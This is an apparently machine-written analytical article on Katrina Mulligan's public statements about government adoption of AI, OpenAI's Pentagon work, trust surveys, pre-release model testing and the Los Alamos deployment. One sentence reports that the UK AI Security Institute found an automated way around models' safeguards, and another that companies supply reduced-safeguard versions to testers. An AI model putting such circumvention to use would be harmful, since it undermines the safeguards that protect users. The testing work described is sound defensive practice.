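# Katrina Mulligan's talks and interviews on AI and national security

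## Her role at OpenAI and the record of her appearances

Katrina Mulligan is a former US national security official who has worked since 2024 for OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. She leads its dealings with American defense and intelligence agencies. OpenAI develops frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and Mulligan is one of the people who publicly explain why the government should use them. In appearances at security forums, defense conferences and universities, and on podcasts, she has argued that agencies should adopt AI faster and that officials and AI companies should work more closely together. She has also discussed which military uses OpenAI should avoid.

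Mulligan helped shape the contracts she defends in public. In UCLA Law's *Katrina Mulligan '07 on artificial intelligence and the future of national security* (2026), a written interview, she described working days spent designing guardrails, structuring agreements with the Defense Department and negotiating their terms.

### Career and titles

Mulligan started in politics as Barack Obama's paralegal and the first hire of his US Senate campaign. She then studied law at UCLA, spent a semester in Amman working on human rights programs for Iraq, and graduated in 2007. She later held posts in the Justice Department's National Security Division, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Counterterrorism Center.

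In 2013 and 2014 she served on the National Security Council staff as Director for Disclosures Response. According to the Blavatnik School of Government (2025), Oxford's public policy school, she managed the government's response to the leaks by Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed the National Security Agency's mass collection of communications data. This part of her career bears most directly on her present job because domestic surveillance is now among OpenAI's red lines, the uses the company says it will not allow.

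She later worked at the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, where she rose to acting vice president for national security, according to Sunnylands' *Katrina Mulligan*. Under President Biden, she was the second-ranking civilian in the Pentagon office that oversees special operations, then chief of staff to Army Secretary Christine Wormuth.

She told UCLA Law that she left government because she had become convinced that the decade's most important national security decisions would be made at AI companies. *Katrina Mulligan on AI, security, and the race to the future*, an article in Oxford's student newspaper Cherwell, reported a different reason: she had learned in public service that "smart and well-intentioned people don't always make the right decisions".

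On 17 July 2025, Mulligan said in the Aspen Security Forum panel *Cracking the Code* (2025) that she had started at OpenAI "about a year and a half ago", which would be early 2024. The Washington Times (2025) likewise wrote in June 2025 that she had joined "last year". But ClearanceJobs, a careers site for people with security clearances, says she joined when ChatGPT was "barely six months old", which would mean about May 2023, since OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022.

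The earlier date is hard to believe. ClearanceJobs follows it with her recollection of ChatGPT as a "junior-high student" until GPT-4 arrived, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023, before ChatGPT was six months old. At Oxford she used the same school comparison in a history of the models, and the ClearanceJobs writer may have mixed the models' history with her own. But she is also imprecise about dates when speaking. At Aspen she said OpenAI's telephone service, 1-800-ChatGPT, had launched "a little over a year ago" when it was seven months old, so the evidence doesn't support a more exact date than "early 2024."

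The Blavatnik School calls her OpenAI's first hire focused on national security. At Aspen, she said more cautiously that she thought she was the first person at the company with any national security background "other than maybe Anna Makanju", an OpenAI policy executive.

Her title has since changed. The National Security Institute's *AI and National Security*, a June 2024 event at George Mason University, listed her as head of national security policy and partnerships. FedScoop's *Inside OpenAI's growing business with the federal government* still used that title in June 2025, although The Washington Times had called her "head of federal partnerships" two weeks earlier. OpenAI (2025) launched OpenAI for Government, its programme for public-sector customers, on 16 June 2025. Ten days later, Washington Technology's *AI companies see openings to improve federal, defense operations* (2025) called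 her the programme's head of national security.

By October 2025 the Blavatnik School described her as "head of national security partnerships", without "policy", and Fortune (2026) used the same title the following March. Sasha Baker, a former acting under secretary of defense for policy, now has the policy title. Nextgov's *OpenAI national security lead endorses ‘appropriate human judgment’ in AI* (2026) called her OpenAI's head of national security policy. It is unclear from the published titles when the change happened. On 3 March 2026 UCLA Law still introduced Mulligan as the "first head of national security policy and partnerships", but this may describe the job she was hired for rather than the one she then held.

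More people now speak for OpenAI on these subjects. Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) described Zier, a former deputy chief of staff to the defense secretary, as the company's lead for national security strategic initiatives. On 2 November 2026 OpenAI appointed Dan Driscoll, a former Army secretary, to a new post advising on national security modernization. In 2024 Mulligan was almost the only person with this background who spoke for OpenAI. In 2026 a company statement may come from Baker, Zier or Driscoll, so it is not evidence of Mulligan's own views.

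### The January 2024 rule change

OpenAI changed its rules on military work before most of Mulligan's statements on record. Its usage policies, the terms that customers accept, had prohibited "military and warfare" uses until the company removed those words in January 2024. Lazzaro noted in *OpenAI is quietly pitching its products to the U.S. military* that reports of OpenAI software projects for the Pentagon appeared within a week.

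Press accounts differ on what else OpenAI removed along with those words. The Washington Times wrote that OpenAI had erased its prohibitions on both weapons development and work with the military. Hays (2024), in *The new ‘land grab’ for AI companies*, wrote that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had removed any commitment to such restrictions from the policy. But the Washington Times article also quotes OpenAI's January 2024 statement to the paper that its policy "does not allow our tools to be used to harm people, develop weapons", conduct communications surveillance or destroy property. The company added that some national security uses did fit its mission.

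OpenAI's own wording is better evidence of the rule than Lazzaro's account, but the two agree that the company dropped its blanket exclusion of the military and kept bans on particular harms. Keeping those bans does not settle Lazzaro's objection that a model can support a deadly operation without being a weapon, and that OpenAI was now seeking work it had forbidden a year before.

OpenAI quickly used this opening to pursue national security work. Paul Nakasone, a retired general and former director of the National Security Agency, joined its board in June 2024. By October, OpenAI had partnered with Carahsoft, a contractor that resells software to the government, in the hope of winning Pentagon work, and its GPT-4 model was part of a Microsoft and Palantir service for classified networks. In December it partnered with the defense company Anduril on protecting troops from drones. Hays reported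 that Meta and Anthropic had also dropped or loosened early restrictions, at a time when most military work with generative AI still consisted of small tests.

The current OpenAI National Security Principles, dated 8 July 2026, describe Pentagon contracts that do not allow OpenAI's technology to be used for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons or for high-stakes automated decisions. The phrase "develop weapons" in the 2024 statement is broader than directing autonomous weapons. However, the two texts are not strictly comparable, because the 2024 statement was about a policy for customers in general and the 2026 principles describe particular contracts.

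Mulligan's arrival and the rule change fall so close together that their order is uncertain. Neither Lazzaro nor Hays connects her with the decision.

### What survives of her appearances

The table lists her known public appearances, and one internal meeting that reached the press.

| Date | Occasion | Record |
|---|---|---|
| 24 June 2024 (podcast release) | National Security Institute, George Mason University: "AI and National Security: Safeguarding Tomorrow" | Audio and a short description; no published transcript |
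| 2 June 2025 | AI+ Expo of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington policy group | Brief quotation and paraphrase in The Washington Times |
| 17 June 2025 (release) | Daily Scoop Podcast | Audio and a description by FedScoop |
| 26 June 2025 | Defense One Tech Summit, Arlington, Virginia | Several quotations in Washington Technology |
| 17 July 2025 | Aspen Security Forum, Colorado | Video and a full transcript with errors |
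| 16 October 2025 | Blavatnik School of Government, Oxford | Livestream; short quotations in Cherwell |
| Late 2025, exact date unconfirmed | The Cipher Brief conference | Quotations chosen by ClearanceJobs |
| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI staff meeting on the Pentagon agreement (internal) | Press account based on a source and a summary |
| 3 March 2026 | UCLA Law interview | Full written answers |
| 2026, probably spring | National Security Institute: "AI on the Battlefield" | Description and list of speakers; no published transcript |
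| 18 August 2026 | 3 Takeaways, an interview podcast | Podcast episode |

Two of the dates are inferred. ClearanceJobs doesn't date the Cipher Brief talk, but Mulligan spoke there of 2026 as the year ahead, so it was probably in late 2025. The National Security Institute lists its battlefield panel among its 2026 events, next to one on the conflict with Iran. The panel's announced subject was developers' guardrails and the government's authority over AI systems it has deployed, after "recent developments" in classified settings. That subject fits a date in the weeks after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon at the end of February.

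FedScoop published its Daily Scoop interview with Mulligan the day after the launch of OpenAI for Government, but had recorded it earlier, on the sidelines of the AI+ Expo, where she spoke on 2 June. The interview is therefore weak evidence of how she presented the new programme. Better evidence is her LinkedIn post, quoted in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Signs $200M Defense Department Deal*, in which she promised to "help accelerate the U.S. government's adoption of AI".

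Her Aspen appearance is the best record of her speaking without a script. She shared the stage with Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic, OpenAI's rival, and the former congressman Charlie Dent, and took questions from the moderator and the audience. The transcript reads like uncorrected speech recognition. Chhabra's first name becomes "turn", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) becomes "the CDO". Most of these errors are harmless, but her remarks on human control include the phrase "taking humans out of the blue for critical decision making", where she must have said "loop". In another passage she lists "nuclear fusion" among technologies that government helped to develop, but the same list in the UCLA interview has "nuclear fission". Anyone quoting her from Aspen should check the wording against the video.

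The UCLA interview is the safest source for her exact wording, but nobody pressed her on her answers. It appeared four days after OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon and does not mention the agreement. What she told colleagues about it is much harder to establish. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI strikes a deal with the Pentagon*, relied on an attendee and a summary of the discussion to report that she and Baker both spoke at the staff meeting. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance*, reported another of her remarks on the contract second-hand, from a colleague's post.

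Press accounts of Oxford and the Cipher Brief conference need more caution. Cherwell printed only a handful of phrases from the Oxford event, which was scheduled for ninety minutes. When someone asked what concerned her most, she named "mass surveillance", "removing humans from decision-making" and "weapon development". Cherwell did not quote her full sentences, so it is unclear whether she meant things adversaries might do, things OpenAI would refuse to do, or both. The Cipher Brief conference is invitation-only and limited to 250 people. The ClearanceJobs article misspells the names of two other speakers, which is another reason not to rely on the date it gives for her hiring.

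Mulligan often repeats her points, which makes it easier to check reporters' quotations. Her line that nobody gets fit by reading about working out appears in both the Aspen transcript and Cherwell. Her claim that government has had no seat at the table in AI's development appears at Aspen and in ClearanceJobs, and she makes the same argument in the UCLA interview. When a reporter's quotation matches something she said in a full record, there is little reason to doubt it. A phrase that appears in only one article is much weaker evidence of what she said.

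The worst gap in the record is 2024, the baseline for measuring any change in her views. In the June discussion, she appeared with Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, and Jamil Jaffer of the National Security Institute moderated. The event was the public launch of an otherwise off-the-record programme for congressional staff. The institute's written description refers to "opportunities and challenges" but attributes no view to anyone. No other text is available, so there is no written record of her remarks to compare with her later ones.

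Press coverage does not supply the missing record. Lazzaro's October 2024 article on OpenAI's turn to defense does not mention Mulligan, and Hays's article the following month does not quote her. On 24 October 2024, OpenAI (2024) set out its approach to national security in response to a White House memorandum on AI, but this was a company statement, not a speech by Mulligan.

The remaining evidence is her own recollection. At Aspen in July 2025, she said that when she started, people in her field were in "a bit of a defensive crouch" and talked about risk almost all the time, but that they had since begun to ask what would happen "if we don't get the opportunity side right". She thought the conversation was getting closer to the right balance. She was recalling early 2024 a year and a half later, while arguing for faster adoption. She was also describing the general conversation, so her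 remarks don't show how far her own views had changed with it.

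## Why she says government must adopt AI faster

Mulligan's main argument is about adoption, the use of AI in an organisation's daily work. She says AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, so most of its benefit comes when people build it into hospitals, supply chains, defense and science. People are slow to use what they don't trust, and only about 30% of Americans trust AI, compared with more than 70% of Chinese people. Democracies could therefore build the best AI and still lose to countries that use it more.

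She set out all of these steps in the UCLA Law interview of March 2026. When she spoke at the Aspen Security Forum in July 2025, part of the argument came from another speaker, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic. He had just divided the contest with China into three races, over who has the most advanced models, whose AI the world uses, and who adopts it fastest. He warned that a country could win the first two and still suffer a "strategic surprise" by adopting too slowly. Mulligan added to his point, citing a study by Edelman, a public relations firm. She said "we" might win the race to artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human abilities). The moderator, Kaitlan Collins of CNN, finished the thought for her by saying that people would be too scared to use it, and Mulligan repeated the words.

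In a UCLA interview less than eight months later, she made the argument as her own and in stronger terms. She called trust "the biggest issue, by far", though at Aspen she had mentioned it only as a supporting point, and she said "democracies" where she had earlier said "we". She was also more critical of the government. At Aspen she saw "glimmers" of improvement and credited the Biden administration with laying the groundwork and the Trump administration with adding to it. In the UCLA interview she said government was moving slower than industry and "far slower than our adversaries".

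She also gave UCLA a reason unrelated to China. She said public institutions must deliver better results to keep their legitimacy but aren't getting more resources, and AI is the only resource she knows of that could make up the difference.

Mulligan has compared AI to electricity to make several points. At Oxford, according to Cherwell, she said that AI may look dangerous now but will become as essential as electricity. At UCLA she used the comparison to explain why the benefits come from integration, and added that electricity had skeptics too. At Aspen she used it to talk about safety. A wall socket could kill anyone in the room, she said, but nobody thinks about it because industry and government worked out how to make it safe enough. The Aspen version fits least well with her call for speed. People stopped worrying about sockets after somebody had dealt with the danger, so the comparison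 supports doing the safety work alongside adoption but doesn't show that hesitant people are mistaken.

### The Edelman survey

The study she cited at Aspen is almost certainly the 2025 Edelman Trust Barometer. Edelman asked half of its sample across 28 countries, "How much do you trust the below technology?" (*Trust and the Crisis of Grievance*, 2025). Respondents answered on a nine-point scale, and Edelman counted the top four points as trust. Edelman's *Insights for the Technology Sector* (2025) reports trust at 72% in China, 32% in the United States and 49% on average.

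Her figures for the two countries are right, but she overstates trust in the rest of the world. At Aspen she placed "China and the rest of the developing world" in the 70s, and at UCLA she said much of the world was above 70%. China was near the top, but only five of the 28 countries were above 70%, and a sixth was at exactly 70%. Thirteen were between 38% and 67%, and nine were at 32% or below.

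The gap has grown since. Edelman polled about 1,000 people online in each of five countries in October 2025 for *Trust and Artificial Intelligence at a Crossroads* (2025). Trust in AI had reached 87% in China but was still 32% in the United States, in line with Mulligan's "consistently around 30%". Gallup (2026) found that, after two years of improvement, Americans' attitudes toward AI worsened in 2026, most of all among young adults.

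The figure is harder to apply to government. The midpoint of the scale does not count as trust, so the 68% of Americans outside the trusting group include people with no strong view. The question was also about the technology, regardless of who uses it. Edelman asked separately about users in the October poll and found that 46% of American employees were comfortable with their employer's use of AI, but fewer than one in five Americans were comfortable with the government's. That result is more relevant to Mulligan's case than the figure she cites, and less favorable to it.

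Some of the distrust may be of government more than of AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review by Stanford's AI institute (HAI), reported that only 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share in any country surveyed. The global average was 54%.

### Does low trust mean low use?

Edelman's October 2025 poll covered attitudes and use together, so it offers a rough test of the step from trust to adoption.

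| Country | Trust AI | Embrace its growing use | Employees who use AI at work at least weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 87% | 54% | 60% |
| Brazil | 67% | 35% | 61% |
| Germany | 39% | 16% | 38% |
| United Kingdom | 36% | 18% | 37% |
| United States | 32% | 17% | 37% |

Workers in the two high-trust countries use AI more, but the difference in use is much smaller than the difference in trust. The United States trails China by 55 points on trust and 23 points on weekly use. Brazilian workers use AI as much as Chinese workers do, though trust is 20 points lower in Brazil. Five countries are too few to settle the matter, and richer and poorer countries differ in many other ways.

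The reasons people give for avoiding AI partly support Mulligan. Among Americans who use AI less than once a month, 70% cited some issue of trust, while 55% cited a lack of interest, need or opportunity. But "too scared" is the wrong description of them. Only 5% said they were uncomfortable with the new technology, while 44% worried about how well companies protect their data. Enthusiastic speeches won't resolve that worry, because it is about how companies behave.

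The Pentagon is the best test of Mulligan's argument because she made a specific claim about it. At Aspen she said that AI was not available at every workstation in the department and would have to be. She was right at the time. James Mazol, a deputy under secretary of defense, told a conference in September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department were using generative AI when the second Trump administration began, mostly on in-house models. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, which gives staff access to commercial models. According to Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*, Mazol said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had now used the platform, about 500,000 of them nearly every day.

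The counts differ somewhat. At the start of July, Kelley (2026) had already reported almost the same total in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*, so Mazol may have been repeating an old figure. A day after Harper's article, Graham (2026) reported a senior official's much higher number in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*. On either count, more than half of the department has tried the platform. Mazol and his colleagues have an interest in comparing well with the past, but the increase is far too large to be explained by that interest.

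This happened while American trust in AI stayed flat or fell, so public trust seems to explain little about the pace of adoption inside government, at least in the military. Chhabra gave a better explanation at Aspen, which was that use rises quickly when a combatant commander starts using the technology and tells everyone else to do the same. Access also mattered, as the Pentagon did not approve ChatGPT for unclassified work until 31 August 2026, "after months of security testing" (Tucker, 2026, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*). That was more than a year after Mulligan's remark and two weeks after her interview on the podcast 3 Takeaways. The platform that first met her demand had launched with Gemini, made by OpenAI's competitor Google.

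Her harsher verdict in the UCLA interview was oddly timed, coming three months after GenAI.mil opened. It still had some basis, since in September 2026 Mazol was describing the spread of frontier models to the secret and top-secret networks as a plan. But Mulligan offered no evidence that adversaries were moving "far" faster. The Edelman survey can't provide any, because it measured what the Chinese public thinks of AI, not what Chinese ministries or the Chinese army do with it.

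People outside AI companies share the broader worry. In *The U.S. Is Good at Building AI, but Bad at Using It*, a discussion for the Council on Foreign Relations, Patterson and Mallaby also question whether American success is inevitable, and they say public support will help decide it.

### Where she would start

Mulligan wants government to start by giving people AI tools. "You don't get fit by reading about working out," she said at Aspen, and nobody gets smart about AI by listening to a panel. She expects the best uses to come from people in uniform and intelligence officers, not from companies. She made the same point three weeks earlier at the Defense One summit, where she suggested starting with toil, Washington Technology reported. For example, she said AI could take over the grueling parts of a junior cybersecurity analyst's day so that the analyst can do what only people can do.

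At Aspen she named two more places to start using AI. One was the military health system, which she called chronically underfunded and where she hoped AI might help with traumatic brain injury. The other was the Pentagon's accounts. Asked whether AI could help the department pass an audit, she answered "1,000% yes" and said that using it for "boring back office things" would free enormous resources. She preferred all of these to starting on the battlefield, where mistakes have the worst consequences.

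Mulligan's description of the second stage has changed. At Aspen she said the real transformation would come from custom models that developers train on government data for jobs with no commercial market, while Chhabra talked about re-engineering how people carry out a mission. By the Cipher Brief conference, probably in late 2025, Mulligan had taken up his theme. ClearanceJobs quoted her as calling chat "the tip of the spear" and urging each agency to find the "three to five processes that define your mission" and reinvent them with AI.

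Her most concrete example is Army contracting. AI Accelerator Institute's *Transforming the enterprise*, an organiser's summary of one of her talks, describes AI doing 500 hours of manual work on each of 250,000 contracts a year. That comes to 125 million hours, or the working time of more than 60,000 full-time employees. The calculation assumes that a small purchase takes as much work as a large one and that AI can do all 500 hours. The summary is an advertisement for the talk and introduces the total with "imagine a world", so the figure is better read as an illustration than as a measured saving. The summary's more modest advice is that the people who own a mission, and not only the IT department, should control the redesign.

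The Pentagon has since moved in this direction. *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation* (Collins, 2026) describes a team already streamlining workflows for the 82nd Airborne Division and the XVIII Airborne Corps.

Mulligan also hoped that agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks in several steps, would be the "tipping point" for adoption. OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent on the day of the Aspen panel, and she described it checking a user's calendar, looking up the people they were about to meet and delivering a report every morning. At the Pentagon, mass use of AI seems to have come before agents were part of regular work. Staff had built 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April 2026, as Harper noted, but anyone can build an agent and abandon it. In September the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the department was still working out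 how to fit agents into its workflows. Her claim that people need the tools in their hands has held up better than her hope for agents.

There is some evidence that using AI also builds trust in it. Edelman's *Top 10 Findings* (2025) reports that trust was 37 points higher among Americans whom AI had helped to understand complex ideas than among those who noticed no effect. This would support her remedy more than her diagnosis, because she told UCLA that change "begins with building trust", but here experience comes first. However, people who already trust AI may use it more and notice more benefit, so the poll can't show whether use causes trust or trust causes use. When Edelman asked what would make them more enthusiastic about AI, 64% of Americans chose more evidence that it was good for the country, and 38% chose fewer nightmare stories in the media. Starting with health care and drudgery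 fits that answer better than compulsion does, since about two-thirds of Americans who distrust AI already feel that someone is forcing it on them.

### What worries her most

When she was asked at Aspen whether officials understood AI, she recalled a "defensive crouch" over risk. She said OpenAI had worked on demonstrations to show officials what each jump in capability meant for drone development, satellite imagery analysis and routine work. So the shift toward opportunity that she welcomed was partly something her company had tried to bring about. The shift did not last, at least outside government. By September 2026, Stanley was answering calls to slow AI development by describing a slowdown as "unilateral disarmament".

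Mulligan has given different answers when asked about her fears. At Aspen, she said the biggest risk from AI was continuing to do things the way we always have, and that when people ask, as they often do, "my answer is always the same". Three months later, at Oxford, she named mass surveillance, removing humans from decision-making and weapon development. In the UCLA interview, she gave essentially the same answer as at Aspen, saying she was kept up at night by the number of skeptics "who do not think the way they work needs to change".

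A change of mind over time would not explain why she returned to where she started. The difference in audiences is a better explanation, but an incomplete one. She gave the Aspen answer to a crowd of security officials during an exchange about the Pentagon's audit, and the Oxford answer at a university event on AI and global security. Readers of a law school's website might also have expected to hear about surveillance, but her answer there was about the skeptics. OpenAI's Pentagon agreement was only days old, so naming surveillance would have invited awkward questions, though she may have written her answers earlier.

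Someone can worry both about using AI too little and about using it badly. Two of the three Oxford fears had also come up at Aspen, but there she presented them as things that scare other people and that OpenAI wasn't doing. With only three short answers to go on, one of which survives only in fragments, the safest reading is that her emphasis depends on the setting and her answer is not "always the same".

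Sarah Yager, Mulligan's colleague and OpenAI's human rights lead, has answered differently. *OpenAI's Human Rights Lead* (Forlini, 2026) reports that what the military could do with AI keeps her up at night.

### The case for caution

Mulligan tells doubters that their objections are out of date. At Oxford she listed the views that AI is "not that good", a "black box" or "too risky", and told the audience that everything they knew about AI was already obsolete. She has been proved right about the "not that good" objection, since models have improved enormously. Cherwell printed no argument from her on the "black box" objection.

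The strongest evidence against the third point comes from her own employer. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, rated a new model "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first to reach that level. OpenAI says that, with suitable tools and access, Astra can find new security holes and work out attacks on a range of well-defended targets without human direction. Some of the risk has therefore grown with the ability, and the people who called AI too risky were not simply describing an old model, though this does not make it dangerous to summarise a memo with ChatGPT. Last year's safety tests are also out of date if knowledge about AI ages so quickly.

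Tedious work can also matter more than it seems. *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports* (Hale, 2026) describes officials using GenAI.mil to generate these reports, a task most of them would probably call toil. Congress supervises the department partly through such reports, and an invented figure in one could mislead the people whose job is to catch mistakes. Stanley has a more practical concern. He told the September conference that AI "is getting put into everything" and that this scared him, mainly because there is not enough computing capacity. He wants the department to be more deliberate and to match the size of each model to its job.

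These objections concern the order and pace of adoption, and none is a reason to keep AI away from government staff. Mulligan partly concedes that order and pace matter, since her list of first uses leaves war fighting until later. Her case is weakest where she treats hesitation mainly as a failure to keep up. According to Stanford HAI, 41% of Americans expect federal regulation of AI not to go far enough, and 27% expect it to go too far. Many of the people she needs to persuade seem to want better oversight first, which a faster rollout would not give them.

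## How she wants government and AI companies to work together

Mulligan's case for closer cooperation starts from her claim, made at the Aspen Security Forum, that no technology as consequential as AI had ever before been developed "exclusively by the private sector" in America. She said the government had been involved in developing electricity, nuclear power, the internet, GPS and the gene-editing tool CRISPR. In the UCLA Law interview, she listed the Human Genome Project instead of CRISPR and added that AI had "no direct government involvement".

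### Is AI the first private technology of its kind?

Some of her examples fit well. The US government built the first atomic bombs and GPS itself, and the Defense Department paid for the network that grew into the internet. Public agencies also led the Human Genome Project, although a private company, Celera, competed with them to sequence the genome first.

Electricity is the comparison she uses most, and it fits worst. Thomas Edison opened the Pearl Street power station in New York in 1882 with private investors' money. Most states did not regulate electric companies until after 1907, and the federal government took up rural electrification only in the 1930s, when about nine in ten farms still had no power. She credits the safe wall socket to industry and government together, but it also owes a lot to fire insurers, who backed the testing laboratory now called UL in the 1890s and helped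 write the first national wiring code. Electricity is therefore a precedent for companies developing a technology first and government setting rules later, which is roughly where AI is now.

CRISPR is a different problem for her argument. University scientists developed it, many of them with public grants. If grants count as a seat at the table, government had one in AI too. The US Navy funded the perceptron, an early neural network, in the 1950s, and the Pentagon's research agency and the National Science Foundation supported academic AI for decades afterwards. In a Hoover Institution discussion, Elizabeth Economy and Amy Zegart call heavy, long-term investment in basic science America's historical model of innovation, and early AI research largely followed that model.

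So "exclusively" is wrong about the field as a whole, but the weaker claim that government does not steer the development of frontier models is much better supported. *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, similarly contrasts the internet and nuclear weapons, which the Defense Department had a large role in developing, with frontier AI, which private firms have driven and commercial incentives have shaped. Companies choose the goals, pay for most of the training and see the results first. Mulligan's argument depends only on the weaker claim, because a new model can surprise officials whoever funded neural networks in 1958.

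Mulligan has said more strongly over time that government is not involved, even though its involvement has grown. In March 2026 she told UCLA that government had no direct involvement. But a federal institute had had an agreement to test OpenAI's models since 2024, and one of those models was already running at a nuclear weapons laboratory.

### Seeing models before release

Mulligan concludes that officials need to "see under the hood" before companies release their most advanced models. At Aspen she said this happened only in "anecdotal ways", when people like her and Chhabra told their own companies that they had to talk to the national security community. She also said the change of president, which she called "no one's fault", had set the companies back at least six months. They had spent a long time educating Biden's officials and then had to start again with "a whole new cast of characters".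 The Washington Times quoted her as saying at the AI+ Expo, six weeks before Aspen, that "doing it safely and responsibly means we have to partner with government".

Her account at Aspen left out a formal channel, the August 2024 agreements by OpenAI and Anthropic to give the Commerce Department's AI institute access to major new models before release. She may have been thinking of defense and intelligence officials, who were not party to those agreements.

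Her phrase also covers both previews and inspections. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* (2025) described a preview in January 2025, when OpenAI's product chief, Kevin Weil, was due to demonstrate unreleased features off the record to members of Congress and administration representatives. OpenAI announced its deal with the national laboratories at the same meeting. OpenAI's *Advancing the next era of national science* (2026) promised "trusted national-laboratory leaders" early access to some models so that they could prepare to use them. Previews like these help customers plan, but the company chooses what officials see, whereas an inspector looks for what might go wrong.

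Inspection has expanded since Aspen. In May 2026 the Commerce institute, by then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the two older ones, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models from five major labs* reported more than 40 evaluations so far, some of them on unreleased models. The companies also hand over versions with reduced safeguards for testing. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) called the result "a seat at the table before models ship", which is nearly what Mulligan had said was missing.

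The White House then went further. President Trump issued an executive order on AI security in June, and his administration completed a voluntary framework for testing models' hacking abilities in August, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*. A month later the administration had still not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about threats mount* (2026). In October, Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that the public did not know which models the framework covered, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments.

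The question about other governments mattered in practice. In September, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that the British institute would not get new models from either company. It can't have lost access altogether, since it published tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra on 1 December. In OpenAI's newsletter *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense*, Richard Johnson described why such testers are useful, writing that the institute had found an automated way around models' safeguards and that OpenAI had strengthened its systems in response.

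By late 2026, the routine Mulligan asked for largely exists, at least for security testing. The testing is still voluntary, and its independence is in doubt. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that staff at the Commerce center, since renamed again, had been told to report informally to a White House office. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues against accepting AI's high-stakes outputs on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence". Mulligan's proposal does not answer that objection, because it would let officials look inside a model without requiring anyone to publish what they find.

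### Los Alamos and the nuclear stockpile

Her main example of cooperation is OpenAI's work with the national laboratories. She was already talking about OpenAI's new projects with them in the Daily Scoop interview, according to FedScoop. At the Cipher Brief conference, she said OpenAI chose to begin its national security partnerships with the laboratories because they "were ready, and they understood what was coming".

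In January 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install an OpenAI reasoning model on Venado, its newest supercomputer. It planned to move the machine to a classified network and share it with researchers from the other two nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. In July, Mulligan told the Aspen audience that OpenAI had placed its model weights at Los Alamos. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever holds them can run it. She told the Cipher Brief audience that going from contract to running model within months was "unheard of in government", and the dates support her claim that it took only months.

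She also said at Aspen that OpenAI had never before deployed weights outside its own infrastructure. That is true only on a generous reading, since GPT-4 was already part of a Microsoft service for classified networks. The laboratory claimed only that this was the first use of OpenAI's *reasoning* models for national security on a government computer of this kind.

OpenAI gave up some control in return. It can monitor how customers use a model that runs on its own servers. OpenAI's *Strengthening America's AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) promised "careful and selective review of use cases" for nuclear security work at the laboratories, and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI may have few researchers who qualify for that work. ClearanceJobs quoted Mulligan as saying roughly half of the research team "aren't U.S. persons".

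She made her boldest claim for the project when Emma Belcher, president of the nuclear threat-reduction group Ploughshares, asked about studies in which AI-assisted war games escalated to nuclear use. Mulligan said she didn't know the studies and that a war game OpenAI had hosted at Aspen had not ended that way, then talked about Los Alamos.

The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon in a test since 1992. Instead, scientists study aging warheads through simulations, laboratory experiments and old test data, and each year the government has to decide whether the warheads are still reliable. Mulligan said this decision gets harder every year. She argued that if AI improves the underlying mathematics and science, the country could maintain its no-testing policy for longer.

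The laboratory has reported much less than that. In August 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said Venado was running OpenAI's o3 model on a classified network. The planned uses included the study of plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium aging matters to the stockpile because plutonium forms the core of the warheads. But the announcement did not mention certifying weapons or avoiding tests, and it gave no results from the OpenAI model. Almost a year later, OpenAI still wrote that the work "explores" how such models can support complex research.

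Her hope is still plausible. Scientific American reports that the Energy Department plans to use AI to search its archive of weapons tests and experiments, some of it on film or in handwritten notes, to help maintain the arsenal. Better science can remove a technical reason for testing, but political reasons would remain. In October 2025 Trump called for the United States to resume nuclear testing because of other countries' programs, not because scientists had lost confidence in the warheads.

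The security objections mostly concern the systems around machines like Venado. CSIS notes that classified weapons systems sit on closed networks, which can still be attacked. The research systems around them are less protected, and AI partnerships bring more companies, data and accounts into contact with those systems. A spy who only wants a company's unreleased weights might break into a system close to nuclear work, and Washington could mistake the theft for preparation for an attack. CSIS thinks this danger may deter some spies but also makes any intrusion more likely to escalate. The exposure is growing, since OpenAI's 2026 commitments include coding tools for about 2,000 researchers at laboratories and universities.

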